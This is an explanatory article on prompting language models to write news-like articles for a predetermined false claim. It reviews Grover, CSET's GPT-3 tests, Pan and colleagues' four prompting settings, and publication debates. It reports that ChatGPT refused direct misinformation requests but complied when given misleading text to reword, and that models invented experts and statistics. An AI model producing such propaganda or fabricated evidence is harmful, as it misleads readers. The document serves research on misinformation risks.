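# Prompting language models to write propaganda for a predetermined false claim

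## Language models, propaganda and false claims: the background

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use these models to draft letters, summarise reports and answer questions, and some use them to write propaganda. In one form of this, called controlled generation, a person chooses a false statement in advance (the predetermined claim) and asks the model for a news story or an encyclopedia entry that treats it as established. The falsehood comes from the person, unlike the false statements people usually complain about in chatbots, which are the model's own mistakes.

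One harmless, made-up example is the claim that a baker in the imaginary town of Pellworth invented the teaspoon in 1742. A language model has no reason to mention Pellworth when asked who invented the teaspoon, but if asked for an article on the baker's achievement, a model working normally can write a page about his apprentices, his rivals and the museum named after him.

### One token at a time

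A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end. Because of the randomness, the same request produces a different article each time.

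The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives more probability to whatever token really came next. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, writes the quantity to be minimised as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

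Here $x$ is a passage from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $x_{<i}$ denotes the tokens before position $i$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to what people wrote. To reach a low loss, a model must learn a good deal of grammar and fact, and it also learns the collection's biases, such as how often one fact appears compared with another.

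A prompt is the text that the user supplies. In controlled generation it has two parts: the instruction text $i$, which describes the kind of text wanted, and the target text, which gives the question and the claim $c$ to be supported. The model receives both as one string of tokens. The probability that it produces a particular article $y$, made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, is

$$p(y \mid i, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, i,\, c)$$

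Suppose an article has reached the words "The teaspoon comes from". With nothing else to go on, a model might give "England" a probability of 0.3 and "Pellworth" one in a million. Put the baker's story into the prompt and "Pellworth" might rise to 0.9. If the two tokens after it have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the three together have 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. (The figures are made up; the direction of the change is not.)

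Each term in the product is the probability of a token given the earlier tokens, the instruction and the claim. No term measures whether the text is true. Truth affects these probabilities only indirectly, to the extent that people wrote more true sentences than false ones on a subject and the model learned the difference. Because the claim is given, $p(y \mid i, c)$ can be high for an article that supports $c$ even if the model would almost never produce $c$ unprompted.

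This happens because pretraining has no target that favours the true over the likely, not because the model produces text token by token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any probability distribution over texts can be factorised this way, and that a human speaker also produces one word at a time. A factorisation of the same form could describe a scrupulously honest writer. Later training can partly supply the missing target, but only by changing the values of the terms in the factorisation.

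### What instruction tuning adds

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a request for an article, it may produce the article, a second request, or the rest of a web page where such a request might appear. Early users got around this by putting several worked examples in the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suspected that prompts without examples worked poorly because they looked too little like the pretraining text. They addressed this with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as ordinary instructions.

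They took a model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and trained the model on the mixture. Then they tested it on types of task they had left out of the training. Without any examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, on 20 of 25 datasets. When the researchers removed the instructions from the training and left only inputs and outputs, performance on new tasks dropped substantially, so the instructions themselves contributed to the improvement. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, the tuning made performance on new tasks worse.

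In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI went beyond existing datasets and used people's judgements. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, they adjusted the language model to score well with the reward model and named the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

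InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but it was also better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test built around common misconceptions, and it made up material about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising. Asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. It sometimes accepted false premises in instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to the shortage of such prompts in training. They called the tendency to follow instructions even where harm could result "perhaps the greatest limitation" of their models, and warned that convincing misinformation might become easier to generate. They let the model comply with requests for dishonest text and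 left it to later work to train models to refuse them.

The same procedure thus reduced the falsehoods nobody had asked for and made requested ones easier to get, so a more truthful model is not necessarily less useful to a propagandist.

### Misinformation, disinformation, propaganda, hallucination

Four terms recur in writing on this subject, and people often use them interchangeably. They differ in whether the content must be false and in what the person behind it intends.

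| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | False or misleading information, whatever the intent | A retired teacher believes the Pellworth story and repeats it in a newsletter. |
| Disinformation | False information spread with intent to deceive | The museum's owner knows the story is false and publishes it to sell tickets. |
| Propaganda | Systematic communication meant to shape beliefs or behaviour for the sender's purpose | Before a vote on museum funding, the town council runs months of posters about Pellworth's real silversmiths and leaves out those of every other town. |
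| Hallucination | False content that a model produces without being asked for it | A pupil asks a model who invented the teaspoon, and it replies with a name and date of its own making. |

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, uses "misinformation" in the wide sense, which includes disinformation. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* instead separates the two by motive. In its scheme, misinformation is false but not meant to harm, while disinformation is false and knowingly spread to cause harm. A third category, malinformation, covers genuine information spread to do damage, such as a leaked private letter. The scheme avoids the phrase "fake news" as inadequate and politicised. The wide sense is more practical for generated articles, because a reader can check whether an article is false but can seldom find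 out what the person behind it intended.

Propaganda need not be false. The word goes back to a body that the Vatican set up in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in the standard textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion*, define it as "the deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" in the propagandist's interest. Their example of propaganda without lies is John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway*. Ford shot the real battle and hid nothing about the film's origin, but he cut in scenes of an American family at home so that an attack on the fleet felt like an attack on every household. Alexander (2026), in *What is propaganda*, also holds that propaganda need not involve deceit, though the truth it offers is always selective. He defines propaganda by intent rather than effect, because people respond so differently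 to the same message. By that standard, an article that persuades nobody can still be propaganda. An article commissioned to support a claim that its sponsor knows is false is also disinformation, and it becomes part of a propaganda effort once the sponsor uses it systematically.

Hallucination is the only one of the four that needs no human purpose. Kalai and colleagues explain it statistically. They asked a leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if the date was known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and they prove that a model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse the two. Birthdays follow no pattern,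 so a classifier must fail on those it has not seen, and the model will make errors even if its training data contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that further training does not fix this, and they propose changing how tests are scored, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

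That remedy may well help the pupil, but it would do little about the Pellworth article, where the person supplied the claim and never asked whether the model was sure of it. The two cases are harder to separate in the details. If the article quotes a museum curator who does not exist, the model invented the curator, but the quote is also a form of the support the person asked for.

### From Grover to the plain request

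*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) was the first well-known attempt to build a generator of false news for study, with the aim of understanding the threat before it became widespread. Language models at the time wrote fluently but were hard to control, so the team built Grover, which treated a news article as five fields: the outlet's web domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Grover learned from 120 gigabytes of news to generate any field from the others. A user could give it an outlet, a date and a headline, and have it write a matching body, then make up an author, and finally replace the headline with one that fitted better. In the notation above, the headline corresponds to $c$, and the outlet, which signalled the style, corresponds to part of $i$.

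The researchers then had crowd workers rate 100 articles in each of four groups: human-written news, human-written propaganda, and Grover's version of each. Raters scored Grover's news below human-written news but found its propaganda more trustworthy than the human-written kind. The average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3 when Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites. The gain is modest, and the researchers asked raters whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which tests style more than belief. Grover could also detect machine-written text, distinguishing its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative. The 92% figure assumed that the detector had 5,000 samples of the generator's output to learn from. Training the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $25,000, which a state or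 a company could easily afford.

Two years later, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested a general-purpose model rather than a purpose-built generator. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) describes how GPT-3 performed on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme with little human help. It did well at expanding a headline into a medium-length story, though it needed extra training to make the results consistent, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a different conclusion. It readily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Working with a person, it took only minutes to produce messages aimed at particular social groups.

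The sixth task was persuasion. After survey respondents read five short messages on sanctions against China, the share opposed to sanctions doubled. GPT-3 wrote the messages, but people selected them, and CSET credited a "human-machine team" in which a skilled operator wrote the prompt and edited the output. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the researchers did not think any existing system could fully replace the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the 2016 election interference, which had relied on hundreds of people.

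Both studies are now dated. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023) describes Grover's results as probably outdated because the model was so small, and the evaluation of GPT-3 as mostly anecdotal. Instruction tuning had since made models easier to direct. Grover's users had to fill in its fields, and GPT-3's users had to be good at writing prompts, but users of the instruction-tuned models that appeared from late 2022 could make a request in ordinary language. Vykopal and colleagues also tried models without instruction tuning and dropped them as "too erratic".

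In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues assume that a model can fabricate a news article in seconds. Much of the misuse research they cover has moved on from the article itself to simulated commenters, invented personas, and the document collections from which other AI systems draw their answers. Once anyone could generate fluent text, researchers also began to study how the request was worded. For example, Pan and colleagues compared four prompting settings in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023).

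## What makes the generation "controlled"

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues compared four settings under one threat model, a description of an attacker, the attacker's goal and the available means. The attacker has a target question $Q$ and wants an article $P'$ that answers it falsely. A generator $G$, which can be any model that writes text, produces the article, and the attacker puts it where other people or computer systems will find it. In the experiments, $G$ was GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. Earlier studies had used weaker models that sometimes made errors in grammar or common sense, and Pan and colleagues thought the resulting articles were too clumsy to deceive people.

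The generator's input consists of the instruction text and the target text:

$$P' = G(p_{\text{instr}},\ p_{\text{tgt}})$$

In three of the four settings, the target text contains both the question and the false answer $c$. The generation is controlled when the prompt includes $c$.

### Four ways to date a bridge

Suppose that the bridge in Pellworth opened in 1887, and that someone wants the world to believe it opened in 1862.

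| Setting | What the user supplies | Where a falsehood comes from | The Pellworth bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENREAD | The question | The model's own error | The model writes a page about the bridge and, having no record of it, gives 1871 as the opening year. |
| CTRLGEN | The question and the false answer | The user | The model writes a news-like account of an opening ceremony in 1862. |
| REVISE | The question, the false answer and a real article | The user | The model takes a local history article, changes 1887 to 1862 and adjusts the mayor's name to fit. |
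| REIT | The question and the false answer | The user | The model states in ten differently worded sentences that the bridge opened in 1862. |

GENREAD takes its name from *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022), which proposed answering questions by having the model write a background document instead of looking one up. Pan and colleagues included it to represent ordinary users who get a falsehood without wanting one. For CTRLGEN, they kept nearly the same instruction but required the document to support an opinion supplied with the question. This target text is the main difference between the two settings. REIT uses the same target text as CTRLGEN but asks for ten rewordings of it instead of a document. The output would not pass for journalism, but Pan and colleagues designed REIT to mislead question-answering systems, and it generally misled them more than the other settings did.

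REVISE also requires a real article on the subject, which the model must change as little as possible, so most of the resulting text is true and written by a person. Pan and colleagues call this setting "resourceful" because it requires something ordinary users lack, though anyone with a search engine can find an article on most subjects. They also class CTRLGEN, REVISE and REIT as malicious, which describes the user they had in mind, since none of the three prompts mentions a motive.

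Pan and colleagues had a language model propose a short, plausible wrong answer to each question, repeated this five times, and randomly picked a proposal that matched none of the accepted answers. So a claim can be predetermined even if no person invented it, as long as someone fixes it before the model starts writing the article. The procedure also limits what the experiments can show, because the false answers were mostly under five words long, whereas a propagandist's claim is often a whole story with culprits and motives. Pan and colleagues left hoaxes, rumours and propagandistic falsehoods to later work.

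Besides hallucination, *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) distinguishes "arbitrary" generation, in which the user asks for misinformation and the model decides what the falsehood will be, from "controllable" generation, in which the user supplies a passage or sentence for the model to reword, polish or expand. Pan and colleagues have no setting that matches arbitrary generation, which shows that a user can intend to produce a falsehood without controlling which one, as when someone asks for any false story about Pellworth. Chen and Shu also count as controllable a method in which the user supplies a true passage and names a type of error to introduce, which stretches the term because the model chooses the false claim.

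### Cases at the edge

Generation of a falsehood is controlled when the prompt fixes a claim before the model writes and that claim is false. This definition doesn't depend on what the user intends or what happens to the article afterwards. It therefore includes some respectable writing and excludes deceptive writing whose claim is true.

A pupil who has to argue in a school debate that the bridge opened in 1862 needs much the same article as the propagandist, but her audience knows that a coin toss decided her side. (Most debating motions are about what should be done, and those involve no false claim.) A novelist may likewise want a newspaper cutting from 1862 for a character to find, and readers will not take it as evidence about the bridge.

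Satire is less secure because its original context often disappears as people share it, and some readers come to believe it. *The Age of Information Disorder*, a guide for journalists, mentions that the fact-checking site Snopes felt the need in 2019 to explain why it checks satire. A satirist might want a solemn report that the council opened the bridge 25 years before building it. The text and the satirist's intent stay the same as the report spreads, so whether it misinforms anyone depends on how people later use it.

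Philosophers disagree about how much intent matters to disinformation. Luciano Floridi's later definition, as summarised in *Fake News and Misinformation*, requires the source to know the content is false and to convey it in order to mislead. Brian Skyrms instead considers whether the recipient ends up worse off and the sender better off. The Social Science Research Council's *Defining Disinformation* reports Don Fallis's objection that a false compliment can benefit the person who receives it. In *What is Disinformation?* (2015), Fallis proposes that disinformation is misleading information that has the function of misleading. Simion's *Knowledge and Disinformation* (2023) drops function as well, and counts content as disinformation in a given context if it tends to produce ignorance there under normal conditions. The report about the bridge could then be harmless in a satirical magazine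 but disinformation in a family group chat.

These definitions disagree about the sincere believer, such as a retired engineer who is convinced of the 1862 date and asks a model for an article arguing for it. If disinformation requires intent to deceive, his article is only misinformation. Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, cite convinced conspiracy theorists as proof that disinformation requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead. On that view, honest mistakes may count too, since an error in a school textbook can also leave its readers ignorant. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, call it epistemic deception when a user, consciously or not, designs a prompt to confirm a prior belief and then presents the result as objective analysis. That seems right about the presentation, but the generation is controlled in the same way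 as a propagandist's, because the engineer fixed a false claim and the model wrote in support of it.

Falsity is harder to apply than it looks, because a true claim can be supported with false evidence. Suppose someone asks for an article proving that a bridge opened in 1887, which it did, and the model quotes a builder's diary that never existed. The reader then believes something true for a false reason. The definition excludes this article because the claim is true, but Germani and Spitale would still object to it. They describe asking a model to demonstrate a predetermined conclusion as "manufacturing the appearance of evidence", whatever the conclusion. Their criterion is broader than falsity and probably closer to what people object to in such articles.

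A slanted rewrite can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose that the bridge partly collapsed in 1902, and the council has a model rewrite its history without the collapse. Every remaining sentence is accurate, but readers conclude that the bridge has always been safe. Fallis wants a definition that covers "true disinformation" of this kind, and an early account by Floridi already treated the neglect of relevant facts as a way for information to go wrong. The rewrite is controlled generation if the council told the model to leave readers believing that the bridge never failed, because that false claim was fixed in advance, even though the text never states it. If the council asked only for a flattering history, the result is propaganda with no predetermined falsehood. The distinction has some practical importance because real campaigns have made heavy use of rewriting.

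Fake news generated to train a detector, such as that of Zellers and colleagues, meets both conditions as fully as propaganda does. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) describes generating texts that support false claims, in the style of blogs, news reports and scientific references, to test how models respond to them. The researchers used an automatic check of whether each text supported its claim, and labelled 500 samples by hand to test the check's reliability. Such research can need tighter control than propaganda does, because a propagandist can simply discard articles that stray from the claim. These texts differ from disinformation in their makers' purpose and in where they end up, though where they end up can change if somebody copies them out of the research collection.

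### What a model can tell from the prompt

The model receives only text, and the formula $p(y \mid i, c)$ contains no term for the person asking. If the debating pupil, the satirist, the engineer and the propagandist all type the same words, the model assigns the same probabilities to the same articles. A user can describe a purpose in the prompt, but the description may be untrue. The model also writes the article before anyone uses it, so the actual use cannot affect the output. Commons Library's *Disinformation vs Misinformation* points out that even human investigators who have the finished article and its history often find it difficult to prove an actor's intent.

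In CTRLGEN, REVISE and REIT, the prompt contains the false answer, so a model can in principle compare it with what it has learned. This may work for the winner of a famous election, but it will not work for an event that took place after the model's training ended, or for the opening year of a bridge in a small town, about which the model may have learned nothing. Even a model that recognises the claim as false cannot distinguish a novelist's request from a propagandist's.

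Chen and Shu's tests suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 responded mostly to a request's wording. They tried each kind of request 100 times. ChatGPT refused 95 of the requests that simply asked for a piece of misinformation, 91 of those that also named a subject and a type, and none of those that gave it a misleading text to reword or expand. Chen and Shu think the last group succeeded because it contained no openly unsafe term. That can't fully explain the result, because one kind of request that did contain such a term also succeeded most of the time, which surprised them. Still, ChatGPT largely refused requests in which the user had no particular falsehood in mind, and these are the least useful to a propagandist. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that generated propaganda "must be tightly on-message for it to be useful".

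### The price in 2023

Pan and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a 200-word fake document cost 1 to 4 US cents, counting only OpenAI's fees for using the model. At that rate, one false document for each of the 1,500 questions in one of their test sets would have cost $15 to $60.

The figure was fairly high even then. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that the model behind ChatGPT cost about a tenth as much as the one they chose. Vykopal and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT could have written all 1,200 articles in their study for roughly $10, or less than a cent each. Neither estimate includes the cost of getting people to read the articles.

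### Whether to publish the prompts and the articles

Low cost was also part of the argument for publishing. Pan and colleagues released their prompts and false documents, and admitted that someone might misuse them. They argued that anyone with access to OpenAI's service could repeat the work without their code, and that the public, policymakers and developers needed to know what was possible. Vykopal and colleagues, who published their code and data the same year, cited the computer security maxim that security through obscurity is not security. They reasoned that withholding the articles would protect nobody if a bad actor could produce the same ones for $10.

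Pan and colleagues also cited the release of Grover as a precedent. Zellers had given three reasons for releasing it. First, the danger was limited because existing generators were neither good enough nor controllable enough to do significant damage. Second, anyone with money could easily replicate it. Third, research on defences needed a strong generator to practise against, especially since Grover was also the best available detector of its own output. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams in all. They opened it to everyone some months later, once others had released large models of their own.

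The precedent supports Pan and colleagues less well than they suggest. They found that language models had become excellent controllable generators of misinformation, which contradicts the first of Zellers's reasons. They also released documents rather than a detector, although other researchers could use the documents to train one. The argument from easy replication still applies, and is stronger than it was in 2019, because copying CTRLGEN only requires typing a sentence, while copying Grover required training a large model.

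Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had already criticized the analogy with computer security, using Grover as an example. Publishing a software flaw usually helps the defenders, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Generated text exploits people's tendency to believe a well-written article, which nobody can patch. Telling people to be more suspicious is a poor fix, since it may also make them distrust what is true. Detectors may not be a reliable fix either. When the Grover team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could then train on many of them.

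Shevlane and Dafoe also respond to the argument that attackers would manage without the publication. States might, they grant, but publication most helps people who can apply a method and couldn't devise it themselves, and there may be many of them. They also argue that researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow, rather than reason that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases.

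The objection to publishing has little force for a plain request for an article. Almost anyone who can type such a request could also think of it, so publishing the wording gives attackers very little. It also does little for defenders, since Shevlane and Dafoe observe that sounding the alarm is redundant where there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. The remaining benefit is that other researchers can check the results and test defences on the same documents. That seems enough to justify publishing Pan and colleagues' simple prompts. The objection has much more force against publishing materials that took skill or money to make.

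Researchers can also restrict a release without withholding everything, by varying what they share, when, and with whom. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, distinguish three hazards. A product hazard is software that people can use for harm as it stands, a data hazard is detailed information or output that helps people with some technical ability, and an attention hazard is the mere idea that something would work. Ovadya and Whittlestone attribute much of the disagreement about release to different beliefs about which danger is greater. Some people chiefly fear misuse, while others fear that restrictions will concentrate power in a few research groups or cause needless panic.

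Researchers have since chosen different points on this scale. *MPCG* (2025), a simulation of how false claims change as they pass between groups, comes with its code but without the claims it generated. A determined attacker could use the code to produce more claims, but withholding the originals makes it less likely that someone mistakes a stray research text for a real one. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) offers its collection of propaganda on request, even though its experiments were too simple to give malicious actors more than marginal help. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) releases the articles of a real campaign, with a warning to cite them as a record of the operation and never as a source of facts. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) leaves open whether anyone should publish models fine-tuned to write disinformation, and how to control access if they do.

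Findings about persuasion raise the same problem as prompts and articles. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) mapped the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims to teach people and models to recognise them. Because the same knowledge could help someone write more persuasive falsehoods, they also tested what an attacker could do with it. A propagandist would probably learn more from that map than from the wording of CTRLGEN.

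## What the prompt controls: length, style, format and argument

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, the instruction text sets the length, style and format of an article. Every factor in the product of probabilities given earlier depends on the whole prompt, so one word of the instruction can change the probability of every token in the article.

Suppose someone wants an account of the Pellworth Bridge with a false opening year, 1862. If the instruction asks for a news story, the model is likely to begin with a place name and a date. If it asks for an encyclopedia entry, "The Pellworth Bridge is a" becomes a likely opening. The instruction also affects the text indirectly, through the words already written. After a dateline, short paragraphs and a quote from the mayor become more likely because news stories in the training data continued that way. They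 would stay likely even if the software deleted the instruction at that point.

An article's length depends on when the model generates the token that marks the end. If that token had a fixed probability $h$ at every step, articles would average $1/h$ tokens, so a probability of 1/300 would give about 300 tokens. In real models, the probability is almost zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a concluding paragraph. A request for a short article therefore works mainly by making the model cover fewer subjects and conclude sooner. The model has no built-in word count, so it has to estimate from the text so far how much it has written.

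### Settings outside the prompt

The output limit also affects an article's length, though it isn't part of the prompt. It is a maximum number of tokens, and the software stops the model there, even mid-sentence. Vykopal and colleagues set it at 1,024 tokens and then deleted incomplete sentences from the ends of their articles. A high limit doesn't guarantee a long article, because the model can end the text before reaching it.

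Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The model gives every candidate token $k$ a score $z_k$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature $T = 1$ the model is four times as likely to call the bridge "stone" as "iron". At $T = 0.5$ it is sixteen times as likely, and at $T = 2$ only twice. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely word, so repeated requests give nearly the same article. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidate words, so lowering it makes an article more predictable but no more truthful. If the prompt gives the date as 1862, a lower temperature makes the model more likely to repeat that date.

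Vykopal and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and had each model write three articles per prompt because the results varied. Users can no longer set the temperature on some newer models. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) had to test GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at the default temperature because the providers didn't allow any other.

### Keeping to a length

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for texts of ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words. When the prompt specified an exact length, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, averaging 75.4 out of 100, and most models scored below 60. The scoring is strict, since a text 10% too short gets 61 and one 10% too long gets 82. Still, no model consistently scored above 40 on requests for 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, over a tenth of responses on average stopped early or declined the task.

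Models missed the requested length partly because they counted badly. Zhang and colleagues had the models add a word count to the end of each text. On long requests, the texts were typically too short and the reported counts too high, and one small model just repeated the number in the request. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes the same weakness in three small open-weight models, whose estimates of their own output length got worse as the text grew. The Llama model counted words better than tokens and also kept better to limits given in words.

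Results also varied between attempts. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent each request five times in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. When asked for a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, with a standard deviation of about a third of that. Some models stopped early with a polite closing remark, and others skipped from the first few sections to the last.

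Most of those models date from 2024 and 2025. The newest ones can write at length, and many write too much. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models a packet of documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. Seven models never exceeded the limit. GPT-6 Astra's 50 briefs all had between 2,146 and 2,504 words. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of 30 briefs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 30, averaging 5,239 words.

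In the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a stated length limit, and adding the limit cut that by about two thirds. Varying how much the model reasoned before answering changed the average by only about 115 words.

The failures at 8,000 words hardly matter for most false news articles, which are much shorter. The articles that Vykopal and colleagues generated averaged between 122 and 482 words, depending on the model, and the human-written false articles they collected for comparison averaged 883. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for reading passages of 300 or 600 words. The passages came within 7 to 12% of the target length on average, with help from software that corrected for the models' tendency to write too little and prompted them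 again when a passage missed by too much.

### Reading level and layout

Reading level was harder to control. Zhou and colleagues also asked for passages at one of five reading levels, measured by the average of four standard formulas for school grade, and only 21 to 32% landed in the right band. The rate rose above 92% when ordinary software measured an existing passage and had the model edit it until it reached the right level. Most bands were only two school grades wide, so a reader might not notice a miss. The formulas also don't measure tone, so an article can have the right reading level without sounding like a newspaper.

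In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) combined three formatting instructions in each prompt, for instance to use headings, avoid bulleted lists and end without inviting further questions. They kept only the harder combinations. Ten models followed all three instructions in 52 to 83% of cases. Gao and colleagues also recorded how each model formatted its answers without such instructions, to identify which instructions went against its defaults. In a closer study, one model followed 84% of the instructions that went against its defaults and 87% of those that matched them, so an explicit instruction usually overrides a default.

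Models fail more often when demands are nested, as in a report that must have three sections, the first with two subsections, one of them a single sentence containing a given word. Mao and Chen tested seven models on 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. The best, GPT-5.5, met every demand in 87% of prompts without nesting, 49% with one level and 35% with three. It got exact word counts right 97% of the time, while four of the other models did so in less than half of cases. A typical news story has a headline, a dateline and paragraphs, with little nesting, so it is near the easy end of this test.

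All these benchmarks use harmless tasks. They show that recent models can write in the form of a news article on request, at roughly the requested length, but they don't show whether a model will argue for a false claim in that form.

### Giving the model a summary

Vykopal and colleagues tested this with 20 false narratives from professional fact-checkers, four each on COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, other health subjects, American elections and regional affairs. For each narrative, they wrote a title and a one-paragraph summary that added context and supposed facts. Ten models each wrote six articles per narrative, three from the title alone and three from the title and summary, for a total of 1,200.

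Human raters scored the 840 articles from the first seven models on a five-point scale, with two raters per article. They judged whether each text was coherent, whether it looked like a proper news article, how far it supported the narrative, how far it refuted it, and how many new and plausible arguments it added for and against. The raters were all European men from the research team, which isn't ideal, but their scores for support of the narrative agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85).

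Adding the summary made articles support the narrative more and refute it less. It also reduced the number of new arguments in favour, meaning those that appeared in neither the title nor the summary. Models tended to repeat the arguments they were given, and had to find their own when given none. The prompts made no significant difference to how coherent the articles were or how much they looked like news.

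In the Pellworth case, a title about the baker who invented the teaspoon leaves the choice of evidence to the model. The article might include a letter from a customer, or it might mention that teaspoons are older than 1742. A summary that mentions a patent and a family museum makes the article more likely to cover them and less likely to include unrequested material. A summary can also fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Some of the models had learned nothing about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and their articles about the war were implausible until a summary supplied that information.

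### Invented evidence, model size and obscure claims

Much of the new support was made up. Vykopal and colleagues found invented names, events and statistics in the articles, alongside real facts used to support the false narrative. None of the six questions raters answered covered this distinction, so the study doesn't measure how often details were invented. They worry that fact-checkers may face large numbers of such details. A fact-checker can answer the claim about the teaspoon once, but every new article may cite another historian, letter and percentage, and somebody has to search for each one before concluding that it doesn't exist. But a named expert who can't be found is often the easiest part of a false article to expose.

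The study included three versions of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. As size increased, the articles became better formed and more like news, supported the narratives more, and contained more new arguments. All three versions almost never disagreed with a narrative. Vykopal and colleagues attribute the trend to size, but the largest version was also released later and trained on data up to June 2021, while the others' data ended in October 2019. Meta's OPT-IML-Max wrote the weakest articles of the seven models despite having 30 billion parameters, and it often continued the prompt instead of following it.

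The models disagreed most with several notorious health hoaxes, such as the idea that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. They supported regional claims more readily, such as the claim that Nigerian voters could print their own voting cards for the 2023 election. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few texts refuting the regional claims, and conclude that models might be especially dangerous in local or emerging campaigns.

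The explanation is plausible and fits the way models learn, but the evidence is thin. There were only four regional claims. Most of the seven models hardly ever disagreed with anything, so the differences between claims probably reflect the behaviour of the two that did, ChatGPT and the open-weight model Falcon. Models also weren't always more likely to dispute a well-known claim. They offered little resistance to the claim that the drug ivermectin cures COVID-19, even though fact-checkers had refuted it many times.

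### Balance, disclaimers and paraphrase

The prompt didn't always control the argument either. Some articles argued both for and against the narrative, although the prompt had asked only for support. Balance is sensible in a model that people consult on disputed questions, and the models evidently still tended towards it despite the instruction. Such articles are not very useful to a propagandist, but Vykopal and colleagues point out that they don't serve readers very well either, because weighing the baker's supporters against his critics suggests that the narrative is open to debate.

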